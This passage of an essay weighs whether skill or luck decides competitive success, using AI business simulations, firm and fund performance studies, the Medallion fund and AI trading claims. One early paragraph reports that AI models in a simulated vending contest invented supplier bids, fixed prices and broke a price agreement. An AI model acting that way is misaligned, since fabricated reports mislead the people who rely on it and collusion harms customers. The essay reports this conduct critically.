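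Later models have done better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a harder version of the test, which lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, which runs the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported a record average of $11,182 in a contest between models running rival machines. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because competition lowers profits and $63,000 is an estimate, but they suggest models still have plenty of room to improve.

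Some of the record balance may have come from cheating. According to TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models coordinated prices and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, made less money than its predecessors, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it also joined in price-fixing less often. Real customers, suppliers and courts would eventually punish much of this behaviour, so a model that learned to do business in the simulation could do badly outside it.

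Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, criticise the original test because the language model that plays the suppliers may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. In their own test, fixed rules decide almost everything. A model runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It can't directly see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay. Research takes days or weeks, and mistakes may show up only when customers leave.

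Only three models ended above $1 million even in their best runs, and all of them did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules. Claude Opus 4.8 built a large customer base and then lost every customer. Chen and colleagues found that the better models were better at inferring hidden facts from noisy data and at forecasting delayed effects, the skills that scarce feedback makes hard to learn. In *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which models manage a network of vending machines and pay for every restocking visit, four of the five models also did worse than a rule-based system for managing stock.

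In these simulations, consistency mattered more than the models' extra reasoning, much as it did for the clinicians. But the rules' advantage doesn't show that the simulated businesses are shallow games, because even in a deep game like chess, a simple rule could beat a player who kept making basic mistakes. To measure how much room there is for improvement, researchers would have to let a program practise in the simulator for thousands of simulated years, or compare players of steadily increasing ability.

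There is much less evidence from real businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase lost money, partly because customers could talk Claude into discounts. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles all at once, so it is unclear which change helped. The business was also too small to test much strategy. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines in operation by that month, with total sales of just over $14,000.

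Advice is easier to test than control, because researchers can give it to some firms and not to others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which some small business owners in Kenya got an AI mentor that used GPT-4 and others got an ordinary business guide. The mentor made no difference on average, because owners who were already doing well gained from it while weaker ones did worse. Barak and Edelman expect human leaders to keep up with AI by judging an AI adviser's suggestions, but in Kenya some owners evidently got much more out of the advice than others. The model is now old, and the trial lasted only months, so it tells us little about five-year plans. Still, randomly assigning the mentor across many businesses let the researchers measure its effects, which no owner could have done from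 one shop.

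## Whether small advantages compound or are lost to luck

The Kenyan business owners who gained from the AI mentor were already doing well. If that happened every year, a small early lead could grow into dominance, and a slightly better competitor might win by staying in business. But luck can compound too, because a firm can reinvest profit from a lucky year as easily as profit from a well-managed one.

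### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one typically grows by 7% a year and the other by 5%. Without luck, the better firm would be about 1.8 times as large as the other after 30 years. Now suppose each firm also has a random shock every year, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in the logarithm of its size. In about a third of years, the shock makes a firm at least 22% larger or at least 18% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

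Assume that the shocks average zero in logarithms and are independent between the firms and from year to year, that neither firm goes bankrupt, and that the better firm never loses its edge. Its chance of being ahead after t years is

Φ((ln 1.07 − ln 1.05)t / (0.20√(2t))) ≈ Φ(0.067√t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. After 30 years this is only about 64%. By then the better firm's edge has added 0.57 to the difference between the logarithms of the two sizes, while luck has typically moved it by 1.55 in one direction or the other.

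| Years | 7% against 5% | 10% against 5% | 15% against 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 57% | 63% |
| 10 | 58% | 70% | 85% |
| 30 | 64% | 82% | 96% |
| 100 | 75% | 95% | 99.9% |

A firm that grows two percentage points faster than its rival takes about a century to gain one step on the skill chain, which means winning three times in four. With a ten-point advantage, it takes under five years. Whether a superior planner would soon dominate therefore depends mostly on how much faster it could make a firm grow, which can't be worked out from the arithmetic of compounding.

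The better firm does so poorly because a shock in the first year still affects its size in the thirtieth. If each shock lasted only a year, the better firm would be ahead after 30 years 98% of the time. It is less likely to lead when it has more rivals. Against 99 firms that each grow at 5%, a firm growing at 7% has only about a 3% chance of being the largest after 30 years, though one growing at 15% would have about a 50% chance. So the largest company in an industry may well be an ordinary one that was lucky.

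The result also depends on the assumption that the firms' shocks are independent. If half the variance of the shocks came from events that hit both firms equally, such as recessions, the 7% firm would be ahead in 70% of races.

### Long winners without skill

Suppose 1,000 firms each have an even chance of finishing in the top half of their industry every year. The chance of doing so ten years running is 1 in 1,024, so about one firm will manage it by luck alone. Over 40 years, about 16 firms will have a ten-year run at some point, and observers could mistake their luck for skill.

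Those firms start over each year, but luck that accumulates can produce much longer leads. If both firms in the race grow at 5%, the same firm is ahead at the end of every one of the 30 years in about a fifth of races, and at the end of at least 27 of them in nearly half.

In *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, Denrell (2004) modelled rival firms that choose how much to produce and whose costs drift up and down at random. Even if the firms start out identical, some can stay more profitable than others for a long time. Denrell concludes that persistent profits aren't necessarily strong evidence that the firms differed to begin with. His model shows that luck could explain long success, but not how often it does.

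Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, compared the records of American companies from 1965 to 2008 with a benchmark in which a firm's rank next year depends only on its rank this year, with the same odds for every firm. They found more lasting winners than this benchmark would produce, but also enough lucky firms to fool many observers. According to *Lucky or Good?* (2010), a blog post on an earlier version of the research, 45 of 865 companies reached the top tenth in at least five years, whereas chance alone would have produced about 37.

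Ivey Business Journal's *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio* describes a version of the method. The researchers ranked over 17,000 companies by return on assets, which is profit as a share of what a company owns, and adjusted for industry, year and size. A company in the top tenth had a 49% chance of staying there the next year. They used odds like these to simulate every company's history 1,000 times. At 49% a year, about one in 600 companies that start in the top tenth would stay there for ten years running. If each year's rank were a fresh draw, only one in a billion would.

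A company with four of its ten years in the top tenth looks exceptional when considered alone, but so many companies have ten-year records that more than half of those with four top years could be false alarms. Keeping the false alarms below 10% would require ten top years out of ten. The researchers applied their method to 228 companies praised in eleven studies of business success. Of the 150 they could classify, only 30 passed this stricter kind of test. The drug company Merck clearly passed, with 22 of 41 years in the top tenth, when 15 would have been enough.

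In *Good, great, or lucky?*, Polson and Scott (2010) examined 53,038 companies in 93 countries. They estimated that 262, or 0.5%, showed sustained superior performance, with an upper limit of 1,076.

Some of the other 99.5% of companies may also have had special skill. The records cover an average of about 12 years per company, and in the two-firm race the worse firm is often ahead even after 30 years, so many companies with a real but modest edge would never be able to prove it. Henderson and colleagues' benchmark may also count some skill as luck. If companies tend to stay in the top tenth because they are well run, the 49% already includes the effect of good management. The test can therefore show that a few companies stay on top longer than ordinary persistence would predict, but not how much of that ordinary persistence is luck.

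### When success attracts success

A company's history happens only once, so nobody can see how it would have gone with different luck. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) avoided this problem by running the same market several times. The researchers invited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers recruited online, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

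In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied more between worlds than between groups of independent listeners. Both effects were stronger in another experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs, as measured by their popularity among the independent listeners, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

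Salganik and colleagues conclude that when people influence one another, there are limits to how well anyone can predict success, however skilled or well informed. This is good evidence that some error in forecasting hits is unavoidable, but a competitor can also try to change which songs become hits. In a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A record company that could fake its first few hundred downloads might gain more than one that judged music perfectly. Compounding can thus shift the advantage from skill at songwriting to skill at manipulating the early stages.

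*Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt that compared researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The narrow winners later received more than twice as much funding. Since the two groups had been judged almost equal, the difference is strong evidence that advantages compound, but it doesn't show that skill decides who gets them. Someone who cites a dominant firm or party as proof that competition is deep needs evidence for both claims.

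One way to look for skill in entrepreneurship is to compare founders' results across the companies they start. In *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had raised venture capital. They counted a company as successful if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. After adjusting for industry, year, location and investors, they estimated that founders who had succeeded before had a 30.3% chance of succeeding again. Those who had failed before had a 21.8% chance and first-time founders 20.9%, so experience alone seemed to add little.

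A gap of about eight percentage points could reflect larger differences in founders' ability, because one earlier result is a poor guide to ability. Suppose each founder has a fixed chance of success, and differences in these chances explain the whole gap between founders who had succeeded before and those who had failed. The chances would then average 24%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A founder one standard deviation above average would succeed 36% of the time, and a founder one standard deviation below average would succeed 11% of the time.

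Some of the skill seems to lie in choosing which industry to enter and when. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had picked a good industry and year the first time were more likely to do so again.

These founders also tended to beat their industry peers with their next company. Gompers and colleagues attribute some of this to reputation, because engineers, suppliers and customers are more willing to commit to someone with a successful record. A reputation would also help a founder who had merely been lucky, so the true spread in skill is probably smaller than 12 points. The results cover only venture-backed companies, and *A Market for Lemons* (2017) describes the wider evidence on repeat entrepreneurs as contradictory.

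A more recent test found hardly any skill among investors. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, compared the portfolios of 8,249 investors with random ones, made by swapping each start-up for another from the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios were no more likely to contain spectacular winners, and only about two percentage points less likely to consist entirely of companies that raised no more money within three years. However, the random portfolios copied each investor's choice of year and industry, so the test couldn't detect skill in making that choice, which is where Gompers and colleagues found the clearest sign of skill among founders. Knicker and colleagues also judged success by how much money a start-up raised in its next round, because they didn't know what the investors earned.

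### What makes a lead grow and what wears it away

The simplest way for a leader to extend its lead is to reinvest what it earns, as both firms do in the race. Larger scale can also lower costs, since a chain with 1,000 shops can spread the cost of new software over more sales than a chain with ten. Reputation attracts customers, staff and lenders. In politics especially, a leader may be able to change the rules, for example by redrawing electoral districts or deciding who may broadcast.

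Rivals reduce a lead by copying whatever produced it. Suppose that in the two-firm race, the slower firm closes a fifth of the remaining difference in growth each year by copying the faster one. Without shocks, the faster firm would end up only about 10% larger. With shocks, it would lead in only 52% of races.

How fast rivals can catch up depends on what they have to copy. Dierickx and Cool's *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989) points out that firms can't buy some of their most important resources and have to build them up over time. A rival can match a price cut the same day, but it may need decades to earn the same trust from doctors or airlines, even if it spends ten times as much. A company can also keep finding new advantages as the old ones fade. Workplace Insight's *What we have wrong about why some companies are more successful* (2019) reports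 that the strategy professor Phebo Wibbens found a competitive advantage can last more than three times as long as the roughly five years researchers had previously believed.

Even a long lead can disappear when the market changes. In *Three Rules for Making a Company Truly Great*, Raynor and Ahmed (2013) describe how the appliance maker Maytag stayed in the top tenth for return on assets from 1966 until the mid-1980s, thanks to leading products and thousands of independent dealers. As large discount stores took over appliance sales, Maytag broadened its range and could no longer charge premium prices. Its rival Whirlpool bought it in 2006.

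How much advantages grow or erode over a century seems to differ by industry. *Superstar Firms through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the top American manufacturers of the 1910s, 1950s and 2010s dated from around 1900. But the top firms also changed substantially over time, and retail and wholesale had no comparable generation. Being early evidently helped in manufacturing, though we can't tell from the founding dates whether the survivors were better managed or just luckier than the other firms of their time.

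A lead can also provoke others to act against the leader. Governments sometimes break up dominant companies, as the American courts did with Standard Oil in 1911, and weaker states form alliances against a strong one. Suppose one country has 40% of the military strength in a region and three others have 20% each. It is stronger than any one of them but weaker than all three together. If it persuades one of them to stay neutral, the two sides are equal, and if that country joins it, their side has 60%. The leader may gain more from skilful diplomacy than from another few years of growth, especially if growth frightens the others into an alliance.

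## Who beats the financial markets, and for how long

While a country that grows too strong may face an alliance of its neighbours, a trader who grows too rich is held back because each large purchase pushes up the price of what they are buying. How much this limits traders matters a great deal to anyone who expects a far more capable planner to start by making money in the markets.

Markets are the best place to look for strategic skill outside games. Prices change every second, money provides a common score, and almost anyone can take part. A trader can act on a good idea within minutes, without approval from a board or an electorate. But the prizes attract thousands of well-paid professionals, who may already have used up most of the opportunities. So even if nobody could beat the markets, we couldn't conclude much about less crowded contests, such as running a health service.

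### How long an edge takes to show

Researchers usually compare a professional investor with an index fund, which buys all the shares in some part of the market and makes no attempt to pick the best. The difference between the two is the investor's excess return. Suppose a manager has a true edge of 2% a year, and luck moves each year's excess return up or down by a standard deviation of 6%. The manager's average result reaches twice its standard error after

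T = (2 × 6/2)² = 36 years

Few careers last that long. This manager has a 28% chance of being behind the index after three years, and a 15% chance after ten. An investor who fired every manager who trailed the index over three years would fire more than a quarter of those as good as this one. Among 3,000 managers with no edge, about 70 would beat the index by two standard errors through luck.

A trader who makes many small bets can find out much sooner. The table shows a trader who is right 51% of the time on equal-sized, independent bets at even odds.

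| Bets in a year | Chance of a profitable year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 98% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

The edge per bet is the same in every row. Someone who picks 100 shares a year could have as much skill per decision as someone who makes 100,000 trades, but their results could still look like luck. In practice, the share-picker's results are even harder to tell from luck, because many of those shares rise and fall together.

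### The case for a low ceiling

All investors together own the whole market, so before costs they earn the market's return on average. If index fund holders earn that return, active investors must also earn it on average. One active investor can therefore beat the market only if another falls behind it, and after fees and trading costs, active investors as a group must earn less than the market. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, call this constraint "equilibrium accounting".

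Professionals could still do well if amateurs did badly. Fama and French checked this for American mutual funds that chose their own shares between 1984 and September 2006. As a group, these funds held something very close to the whole market, and before fees their combined money earned within 0.2 percentage points a year of comparable passive investments. After fees, it earned 0.8 to 1.1 points less.

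The average could be zero because very good managers offset very bad ones, so Fama and French simulated what luck alone would produce. They took the monthly returns of 3,156 funds and subtracted each fund's average excess return, which left the usual ups and downs but no effect of skill. Then they drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and calculated how every fund would have done in those months. They did this 10,000 times. Using the same months for every fund preserved the tendency of funds to do well or badly together.

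Before fees, the real records were more spread out than the simulated ones at both ends. The fund that ranked above 95% of the others had an average excess return 2.04 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.68 in a typical simulation. The fund that ranked above only 5% of the others was 2.19 standard errors below zero, compared with 1.71. So some managers were better than chance and others were worse. After fees, nearly all the real funds did worse than simulated funds whose managers all had just enough skill to cover costs.

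Fama and French estimate that managers' true edges, before fees, have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. On that estimate, fewer than one manager in six has an edge above 1.25%, and about one in 44 has an edge above 2.5%. The average fund charged fees of about 1.3%. If luck moves a manager's returns by a standard deviation of 6% a year, a manager whose edge is one standard deviation above average would need a 92-year record for that edge to reach two standard errors.

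The true spread might be wider. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that Fama and French's method can miss skill even when some funds have large true edges. They also found that a rival method, which had produced stronger evidence of skill, too often detects skill when no fund has any. Even a correct estimate of the spread would describe only today's professionals. When everyone in a market is able, results can be close even if there is plenty of room for better play, as in a tournament for grandmasters.

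### Past winners among mutual funds

A simpler test is whether funds that do well keep doing well. S&P Dow Jones Indices, an index provider with a commercial interest in index funds, regularly publishes such a test. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues report that among funds investing in large American companies, only 4.5% of those in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. They take this as evidence that outperformance tends to be luck.

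The yearly figures suggest another explanation. Of those 334 funds, 196 (59%) were in the top half again in 2022, but only 23 (7%) were there in both 2022 and 2023. By luck alone, about 98 of the 196 would have stayed in the top half in 2023. It is unlikely that so many managers lost their skill at once. More likely, they held similar kinds of shares, which did well in 2021 and 2022 and then fell behind together.

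The same effect can make managers look skilful. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, almost double the 25% expected by chance. This is no better evidence of skill than the earlier result is of luck, because when hundreds of funds share a style, their records contain far fewer independent results than the number of funds suggests.

Such a test would hardly detect moderate skill anyway. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* cites an estimate that about 92% of the variation in funds' results is random. If skill explains the other 8% of the variation in any one year, about 10% of top-half funds would stay in the top half for four more years, compared with 6.25% by luck alone. A fund's average record would depend equally on luck and skill after 11 or 12 years, by the same arithmetic that gave 74 games for a baseball team.

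Funds that do badly are also more likely to disappear. Ganti and colleagues found that 23% of the worst-performing quarter of American share funds closed or merged with others within the next five years, compared with 10% of the best-performing quarter. Anyone who studied only the survivors would therefore overestimate how well the average manager does. InvestmentNews' *Active managers face shrinking odds of beating indexes, Morningstar finds* includes the failures, and reports that only 21% of actively managed funds both survived and beat passive alternatives over the ten years to 2025. This is a good reason for an ordinary saver to buy an index fund, but the figure measures what customers received after fees, so managers could be highly skilled and keep all the gains for themselves.

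### Where the gains from skill go

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) explains how competition between investors could produce this result. When a fund does well, investors conclude that its manager is probably skilled and give it more money. A larger fund is harder to run, because its orders move prices and it has to invest in more than its best ideas. Investors keep adding money until they can expect no more than an index fund would return. At that point, the fund's past success no longer predicts its future returns, however good its manager is.

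Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, give a simple version of the mathematics. Suppose a manager's excess return before fees is a − bq, where a is the return on the first dollar, q is the amount of money the manager actively invests, and b measures how fast the edge shrinks. The manager extracts q(a − bq) dollars a year from the market. This is largest when q = a/2b, and the most the manager can extract is

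V = a²/4b

Suppose a manager's edge over the index starts at 6% and falls by one percentage point for each extra $1 billion actively invested. The manager does best by actively investing $3 billion, which earns an excess return of 3%, or $90 million a year. If the fee is 1%, the fund can grow to $9 billion, with the other $6 billion in an index, before fees take up the whole $90 million. At that size, investors earn the index return after fees, and the manager's company receives the full $90 million.

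A better manager, who starts at 9% and loses the edge at the same rate, can extract about $200 million a year. With the same fee, that fund grows to about $20 billion, and its investors also earn just the index return. The two funds' returns are therefore identical, even though the better manager extracts more than twice as much money, and the difference in skill shows only in the size of the funds.

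Fama and French object that investors did worse than this model predicts, losing roughly the amount of the fees. Berk and van Binsbergen reply that the comparison was unfair because Fama and French's benchmarks ignore trading costs and include strategies, such as favouring small companies, that weren't available as index funds until the 1990s. They instead compared each fund with index funds that Vanguard was selling at the time. By that standard, investors' average excess return after fees was indistinguishable from zero.

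The reply is persuasive about what savers could have done with their money. But if a simple rule could have matched a manager's results, the manager's skill may have been finding the rule early. That skill would disappear from the record once everyone else learned the rule.

Berk and Green's model is still disputed. In a 2002 working paper, they inferred from the flow of money and the rate at which funds closed that about 80% of managers had enough skill to earn back their fees, far more than Fama and French allow. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model wrongly accounts for changes in a fund's size caused by its own investment returns, and proposes another explanation of how money follows performance.

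### Skill measured in dollars

Peter Lynch's edge shrank in percentage terms but grew in dollars while he ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. According to Berk and van Binsbergen, he beat his benchmark by 2% a month in his first five years, when he managed about $40 million on average. In his last five years he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but the fund had grown to more than $10 billion, so the amount he extracted from the market rose from less than $1 million a month to over $20 million.

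Berk and van Binsbergen calculated this dollar figure for 5,974 funds between 1977 and 2011. The average fund extracted about $3.2 million a year, but the median fund lost $20,000 a month. One fund in ten gained at least $750,000 a month, and one in a hundred gained at least $7.8 million. Most funds lost money against the index, but the largest funds tended to have the better managers, so the industry as a whole came out ahead.

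The funds that had done best by this measure tended to keep outperforming the worst for as long as ten years, much longer than earlier researchers had found by comparing returns. The total fees a fund collected predicted its later success even better than its past record did, which suggests that investors can recognise skill. These results are better evidence of skill than a single winning streak, because the researchers ranked the funds first and then compared groups of them over later periods.

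About half of the $3.2 million came from spreading customers' money over many shares, a useful service that requires no strategy, rather than from outwitting other traders. Berk and van Binsbergen also measured funds rather than people, so the company's analysts or computers may have produced part of the other half. Their theory doesn't easily explain why the median fund lost money, since a manager with no skill could avoid losses by quietly copying an index. Some of the losses must be bad luck, but some managers were probably too confident to copy the index.

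On a $10 billion fund, an edge of 1.25%, equal to Fama and French's spread, is worth $125 million a year. A competitor may therefore earn an enormous amount from a small edge if it can be applied to enough money, which the percentage return alone doesn't show.

### Why prices are never perfect

If prices always reflected everything anyone could know, nobody would earn anything by studying companies, so people would stop, and prices would become less accurate. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded from this in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't be perfectly accurate if information costs money. They proposed an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices stay wrong by just enough to pay the people who correct them.

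Suppose mispriced shares offer a total profit of $20 million a year, research costs each firm $1 million a year, and the firms that do research share the profit equally. With ten firms, each receives $2 million, so others join. With 20 firms, each only covers its costs, and nobody else has a reason to enter. If they all gave up, the first to return could collect the whole $20 million. In a real market, the total profit would shrink as more research made prices more accurate, so fewer firms would enter.

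Even when the 20 firms have no profit left, a newcomer who can do the same research for $100,000 would make about $850,000 a year, so the market is efficient only for firms with ordinary costs. If everyone's costs fell to $100,000, more firms would enter until profits disappeared again. A far more capable trader would therefore gain most while its methods were secret or too hard for others to copy.

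Somebody has to lose the money that informed traders make. Berk and van Binsbergen imagine an ordinary saver who wants to buy the whole market. An informed investor who knows that the market is overpriced will sell to the saver, while one who knows that it is underpriced will wait for a better offer. The saver pays the market price either way, but is more likely to find a willing seller when that price is too high. Even sensible people can lose money this way, because they have to save for retirement and spend the savings later, whatever the state of the market.

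Some traders profit by being faster than rivals who have the same information. Suppose a share price jumps in New York, and ten firms see that the matching price in London is now out of date. The first to trade makes £100 and the others make nothing. If there are 1,000 such opportunities a day, a firm that is always a millionth of a second ahead will make £100,000 a day. When a rival buys faster equipment, the £100,000 goes to the rival instead.

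This race is extremely deep when measured by win rates, because the faster firm wins every time and another firm can always become faster. But greater speed doesn't make the prize larger, and the race rewards engineering rather than strategy. A machine that made better plans would gain nothing from them here unless it also reacted faster.

### The Medallion fund

The Medallion fund is the best-known exception to the rule that traders can't beat the market by much. It is run by Renaissance Technologies, an American company founded by the mathematician James Simons. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman made these figures public in a 2019 book. The finance professor Bradford Cornell, who analysed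 them, said he had never seen anything like it in his career of reading about investment performance.

The fund's fees are also unusually high. *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (Duprey, 2026) gives them as 5% of the money in the fund plus 44% of the profits, which would leave investors with about 34% from a return of 66%. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, which summarises Cornell's paper, gives the average return after fees as 39.2%, so the fund must have charged less for part of the period. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) puts the compound return after fees at 35–40% a year, still several times the market's 10%.

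Luck can't plausibly explain how far Medallion beat the market. Suppose 10,000 funds had no skill, and chance moved each fund's return above or below the market's with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points a year. Over 31 years, the luckiest would beat the market by about four points a year. If the funds took much bigger risks, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the luckiest would beat it by about 21 points a year. Medallion beat it by more than 50 points a year before fees. According to The 7 Circles, Cornell also found that the fund tended to move slightly against the market, so its returns weren't a reward for taking the market's ordinary risks.

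Medallion could have avoided a losing year with only a small advantage on each trade. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* describes thousands of short-term positions, some of which gain when prices rise and others when they fall. A trader who is right 51% of the time would almost never lose money over 100,000 independent bets. Thousands of slightly better guesses about individual prices also earned more than perfect foresight about the market as a whole would have. LeCompte reports that Medallion's compound return was 63.3% a year, while an imaginary investor who always knew when to be in the market and when to stay out would have made 39.8%.

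This strongly supports one part of the deep view. Most professionals in the same market, with access to many of the same prices, struggled to cover their fees, while one group found a far larger edge. A study of ordinary fund managers in 1988 would have given no evidence that such an edge was possible. The edge also doesn't seem to have depended on Simons himself. Duprey reports that returns before fees rose from 62% to between 75 and 80% after Simons stepped back in 2010. If that is right, much of the skill lay in the company's data and methods, not in one person's judgment.

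But Medallion has kept its edge by staying small. The 7 Circles reports that the fund now serves only the company's employees and seems to pay out large sums each year to keep its size constant. By Cornell's calculation, $100 invested in 1988 would have become $398.7 million by 2018. If the fund had started with $1 billion and reinvested everything at the same rate, it would have ended with about $4,000 trillion, far more than all the wealth in the world, but it would have run out of mispriced shares to buy long before then.

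A limit on capacity turns compound growth into steady income. Suppose a trader starts with $1 million, earns 66% a year, and can invest at most $10 billion before the edge disappears. The trader reaches the limit after about 18 years and makes $6.6 billion a year from then on. After 30 years the trader has about $88 billion, whereas unlimited growth would have produced about $4 trillion. $88 billion could buy a very large company or pay for many election campaigns, but it would not by itself give its owner control of a major economy.

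Renaissance's own history suggests that the limit is hard to escape, because the people who found Medallion's extraordinary edge couldn't simply repeat it in the company's other funds. Whyte (2020), *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*, reports that those funds trailed Medallion by 17 to 19 percentage points in a period that ended on 17 April 2020. That spring was unusually turbulent, but Cornell had already called the other funds' returns "relatively mundane" over a longer record.

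A more capable competitor might find ten edges of the same kind and earn ten times as much. How much it could earn from trading therefore depends on how many such edges remain undiscovered, and we can't infer that number from Medallion's record. We hear about Medallion because it succeeded. Many equally able teams may have looked for similar patterns, found none, and closed before anyone wrote about them. Although luck doesn't explain Medallion's returns, it could explain why this team found the patterns and others did not. If one team in 500 succeeds, a new team with the same ability should expect to fail.

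### Claims about AI traders

AI companies have begun to claim returns higher than even Medallion's. Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that he met a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. That is an average of almost fivefold growth every month. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a "market-neutral" portfolio, designed so that general rises and falls in share prices cancel out. Alexander believes both claims, but neither comes with audited accounts.

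If every bet on Kalshi were fair, the first trader would have had at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, whatever the betting strategy. Luck is a reasonable explanation only if tens of thousands of people took similar risks, in which case we would probably hear from the one who won. If the account's history showed thousands of modest bets rather than a dozen all-or-nothing wins, that would be strong evidence of skill.

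The second claim is easier to explain by luck. Suppose a portfolio of this kind gains or loses about 15% a year by chance. An unskilled trader would then beat the market by 25% in about one year out of 20. Among 20 start-ups with no skill, there is a 62% chance that at least one would have a year that good. Alexander grants that the result could be luck, but adds that the company had beaten Kalshi and a similar site, Polymarket, by comparable margins. Three good results from one system would be harder to explain by luck, unless the company picked them from a larger set of results.

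Alexander reports that a bot made by Preseen beat all the human entrants in Market Pulse, a forecasting tournament about finance. He thinks the best bots may be slightly better than the best people at forecasting finance and slightly worse on other subjects. That lead in finance, if it exists, is far too small to explain a 57,000-fold profit.

Alexander's explanation is that the bots make many more bets. A person may need several hours to find a badly priced bet and several more to work out what it is worth, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. If each bet yields $200, someone who finds one every working day makes about $50,000 a year, while a program that finds 300 a week makes about $3 million, even if its judgment is no better.

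However, the program also runs out of easy money much sooner. Alexander asked the founder who had made $2 million whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again over the next seven months, which would have made him one of the richest people in the world. The founder said no, because the easy money on Kalshi was limited, his AI had already taken it, and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him.

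## Productivity gaps between firms and between workers

Plants that make similar goods in the same country often differ greatly in how much they produce from the same workers, machines and materials. This suggests that manufacturers can miss opportunities for profit for much longer than traders, whose easy profits soon attract competitors. People who think competition is a deep game can cite these productivity gaps as evidence that skill matters and that most firms play badly. How well the gaps support that view depends on what causes them and on what we can infer from them about performance better than today's best.

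### What a plant gets from its inputs

Output per worker is a poor guide to how well a plant is run, because it flatters any plant that owns more machines. Economists therefore prefer *total factor productivity* (TFP), the output a producer gets from a given combination of inputs. A common formula is

TFP = Y/(K^a L^b M^c)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and M is materials. The exponents show by what percentage output rises when a plant has 1% more of each input. Suppose a is 0.2 and one plant has twice as much capital as another, but the same labour and materials. The formula leads us to expect about 15% more output from it. If it actually produces 30% more, its TFP is about 13% higher.

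Syverson (2010) says in *What Determines Productivity?* that TFP is in some ways "a measure of our ignorance", because it includes every unmeasured cause of higher output. Good management is one such cause, but so are better-trained workers and software that doesn't appear in the accounts.

An industry's 90–10 ratio is the productivity of its 90th-percentile plant divided by that of its 10th-percentile plant. Syverson found that the ratio averaged 1.92 across narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, so the more productive plant made almost twice as much from the same measured inputs. In an industry whose spread was one standard deviation wider than average, the ratio was about 2.3.

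These gaps last longer than one lucky year. Syverson reports that 60 to 80% of a plant's lead, measured in logarithms, typically carries over to the next year. If nothing else affected the lead, a plant twice as productive as the average would still be 6 to 25% ahead after five years. He also reports that more productive plants are more likely to survive in almost every country and industry that researchers have studied.

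The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024) has the latest official American figures, covering 86 manufacturing industries up to 2021. In the average industry, the plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour worked as the plant at the 25th. For TFP the ratio was only 1.7, so a large part of the difference in output per hour came from machines and materials. If the logarithms of productivity follow a bell curve, a 75–25 ratio of 1.7 implies a 90–10 ratio of about 2.7.

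The Bureau notes that a plant's size, age and location explain little of the spread in productivity. Differences in management could explain much of the rest, but so could differences unrelated to skill.

### What else the gaps contain

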